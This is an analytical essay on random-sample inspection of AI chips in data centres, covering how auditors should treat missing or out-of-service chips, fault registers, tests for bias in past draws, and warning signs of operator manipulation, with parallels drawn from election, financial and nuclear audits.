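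An honest operator will sometimes be unable to produce a selected chip because it is out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia chips, whose servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, 26% of draws from an honest operator would include at least one out-of-service chip, but only about one in 300 would include three or more.

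Other data centers may have higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on IBM's AI systems, where many failures need repair by the vendor. If 5% of chips fail each month and a repair takes two weeks, about 2.5% are out of service at any time, and 19% of honest draws would include three or more of these chips. The allowance should therefore depend on the operator's own fault history from before the draw.

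A chip out of service is usually still in the building, though. Inspectors can read the serial number of a dead chip, look for tampering, and check any usage records stored elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald cite a yearly replacement rate of about 0.45% for a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips. At that rate, fewer than 1% of draws would include a chip that the operator had replaced in the ten days since closing the list.

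### Missing ballots, lost documents and inaccessible uranium

Election auditors draw ballots from a *manifest*, which lists how many ballots each container holds. If the manifest is wrong, the draw may select the 142nd ballot in a container that holds only 140. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) proposed counting such a ballot as whatever would most weaken the evidence for the reported winner, for instance as a vote for every loser. It proved that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result within the audit's limit, and that auditors need not assume the worst about missing ballots that were never selected. *MERGE* (2024), a scheme for voting in person at remote locations, uses the same rule for paper ballots delayed or lost in the mail.

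The method also covers items missing from the list, as long as auditors know an upper limit on the true total. Suppose an operator lists 100,000 chips, but sales records suggest it may own up to 100,500. The program would draw from 100,500 numbers, and inspectors would count any number above 100,000 as a misused chip. Even if the operator were honest, there would be a 26% chance of drawing at least one such number. A false alarm in an election audit leads to more counting, but between rival states it could lead to an accusation of cheating. The method therefore seems better suited to deciding when to investigate than to deciding who is guilty.

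Financial auditors distinguish between items that a test doesn't apply to and items they should be able to test but can't. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, an auditor who draws a properly voided check examines a replacement. If the documents for a valid payment are lost and no other suitable test is possible, the auditor counts the payment as an error.

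The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard, also requires the auditor to consider why the item is unavailable and whether the reason points to fraud. In one of its examples, an auditor who tolerates a 5% error rate may accept the result if a sample of 60 items contains no errors, but may not if it contains two or more. By that reasoning, two unexplained missing chips in a sample of 60 could be enough to stop an inspector from vouching for a data center.

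Nuclear inspectors expect access to everything on the inventory. IAEA guidance recommends that if an operator cannot prepare the material as required, its senior managers explain why in writing before the inspection. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council merely because inspectors cannot verify that nobody diverted material.

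### Comparing the rules for absent chips

| Rule | Chance of escape with 4,000 misused chips | Effect on an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse up to three chips | 78% | None |
| Replace up to three chips, but keep the absences on record | 76% in one draw, falling as the record grows | A few recorded absences |
| Excuse only faults registered before the draw | About 12% with room for 500 chips on the register | It must keep the register up to date |
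| Count every absence as a finding | 8.6% | False findings in up to 26% of draws, at 99.5% availability |

A fault register works because the operator has to fill it in before learning which chips will be sampled. The operator files it with the chip list and includes its hash in the committing statement. The register needs a size limit, because without one the operator could falsely register all 4,000 of its misused chips. With a limit of 500, the other 3,500 would stay off the register, and a random sample of 60 chips would miss all of them about 12% of the time (0.965^60). The limit should be based on the fault history, and inspectors should still examine registered chips as far as possible.

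Keeping a record of absences works more slowly. An operator that excused every misused chip would report about seven absences over three draws. The chance that an honest operator with 0.5% of its chips out of service would report that many is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the draws are monthly, the forbidden training run may be over before the pattern is clear.

The best rule seems to be that a missing chip counts as a finding unless the operator registered the fault beforehand or can produce the chip by a short deadline. Cankaya wants rivals to agree on a procedure that reveals more information in steps until they can tell whether an anomaly came from technical error or malice. For a missing chip, inspectors could first ask for the dated fault report, then examine the neighboring chips, and then open the whole rack. If none of this explains the absence, it remains a finding.

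The deadline can depend on why the chip is missing. The operator must still produce a broken chip, since they can hand over what remains of it. If a chip has moved, the operator could show shipping papers from before the draw and have a day or two to produce it. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or comparable office, and investigating if a chip is late or missing.

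Inspectors also need to confirm that they have the real chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent there. Inspectors can guard against this by switching the chip on and verifying its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

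"The chip is in use" is a poor excuse for not producing it. Data centers routinely *drain* a server before maintenance by letting its current jobs finish and sending it no new ones. The rules can allow a few hours for this during the freeze, but not an open-ended wait for a training run to finish. The inspecting side could also lend a replacement chip, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

A secrecy law or court order may prevent access to some chips. The operator should declare those chips before the draw, so that the parties can agree on another way to check them, such as using inspectors with security clearance. If they can't agree, the inspectors' conclusion should cover only the rest of the list.

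### Testing past draws for bias

A company that owns 10% of the chips in a region can expect about six of 60 picks. Suppose it gets 12 and complains that somebody is targeting it. If the draw was fair, the chance of 12 or more is

Σ C(60, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(60−k), for k from 12 to 60, ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 60 picks. This is a *binomial test*, and many people would consider a result below 5% suspicious.

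But the company complained because it had received 12 picks. If ten companies each own 10% of the chips, the chance that at least one of them gets 12 or more picks is about 14% in a single draw and about 84% over 12 monthly draws. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% for the whole year, the parties would need to ignore any count below 16 picks.

A better test of the suspicion uses new draws. If somebody is steering 20% of the picks to this company, it will get about 144 of the next 720 instead of 72. Chance typically moves that total by only about eight, so a year of draws would be enough to tell the difference. The test must use the company's share of each month's list. It must also include any draw that was canceled after somebody knew its sample, because selective cancellations could otherwise hide a bias or make a fair draw look biased.

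None of this detects an operator that steers the sample away from its misused chips, because nobody else knows which chips those are. If a whistleblower later identifies the 4,000, inspectors can check whether past samples included any of them. The chance that three fair draws from the period of misuse would all miss them is 0.086³, or about one in 1,600. This is another reason to keep the files for years.

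### Warning signs

Every sign in this table can have an innocent cause, so the agreement should fix the responses in advance.

| Warning sign | Innocent cause | Possible manipulation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cancellations | Bad weather, illness | Discarding unwelcome samples | Keep the sample for the next visit, and open the secrets for canceled visits |
| Late chip lists | Staff shortages, software faults | Fitting the list to a seed that the operator can predict | Call off the draw before the pulse, and treat a second late list as a refusal |
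| Unopened commitments | A lost file | Avoiding a sample, or choosing among several commitments | Recover the value from shares if possible, and otherwise apply the agreed penalty |
| Unexplained change of time or source | A beacon outage, a typing error | Trying several pulses | Use the original time and source unless the published fallback applies |
| Two versions of H | A mix-up between drafts | Choosing between two lists | Call off the draw if outsiders' receipts don't settle the matter before the pulse |
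| More absences among drawn chips than the fault register predicts | A faulty batch | Holding back misused chips | Examine the neighboring chips, and draw extra chips with a new seed |
| Reserves taken out of order | A clerical error | Sparing or targeting a particular chip | Open the skipped chips as well |
| One company drawn unusually often | Chance | A steered seed | Repeat the calculation, and test the suspicion on later draws |
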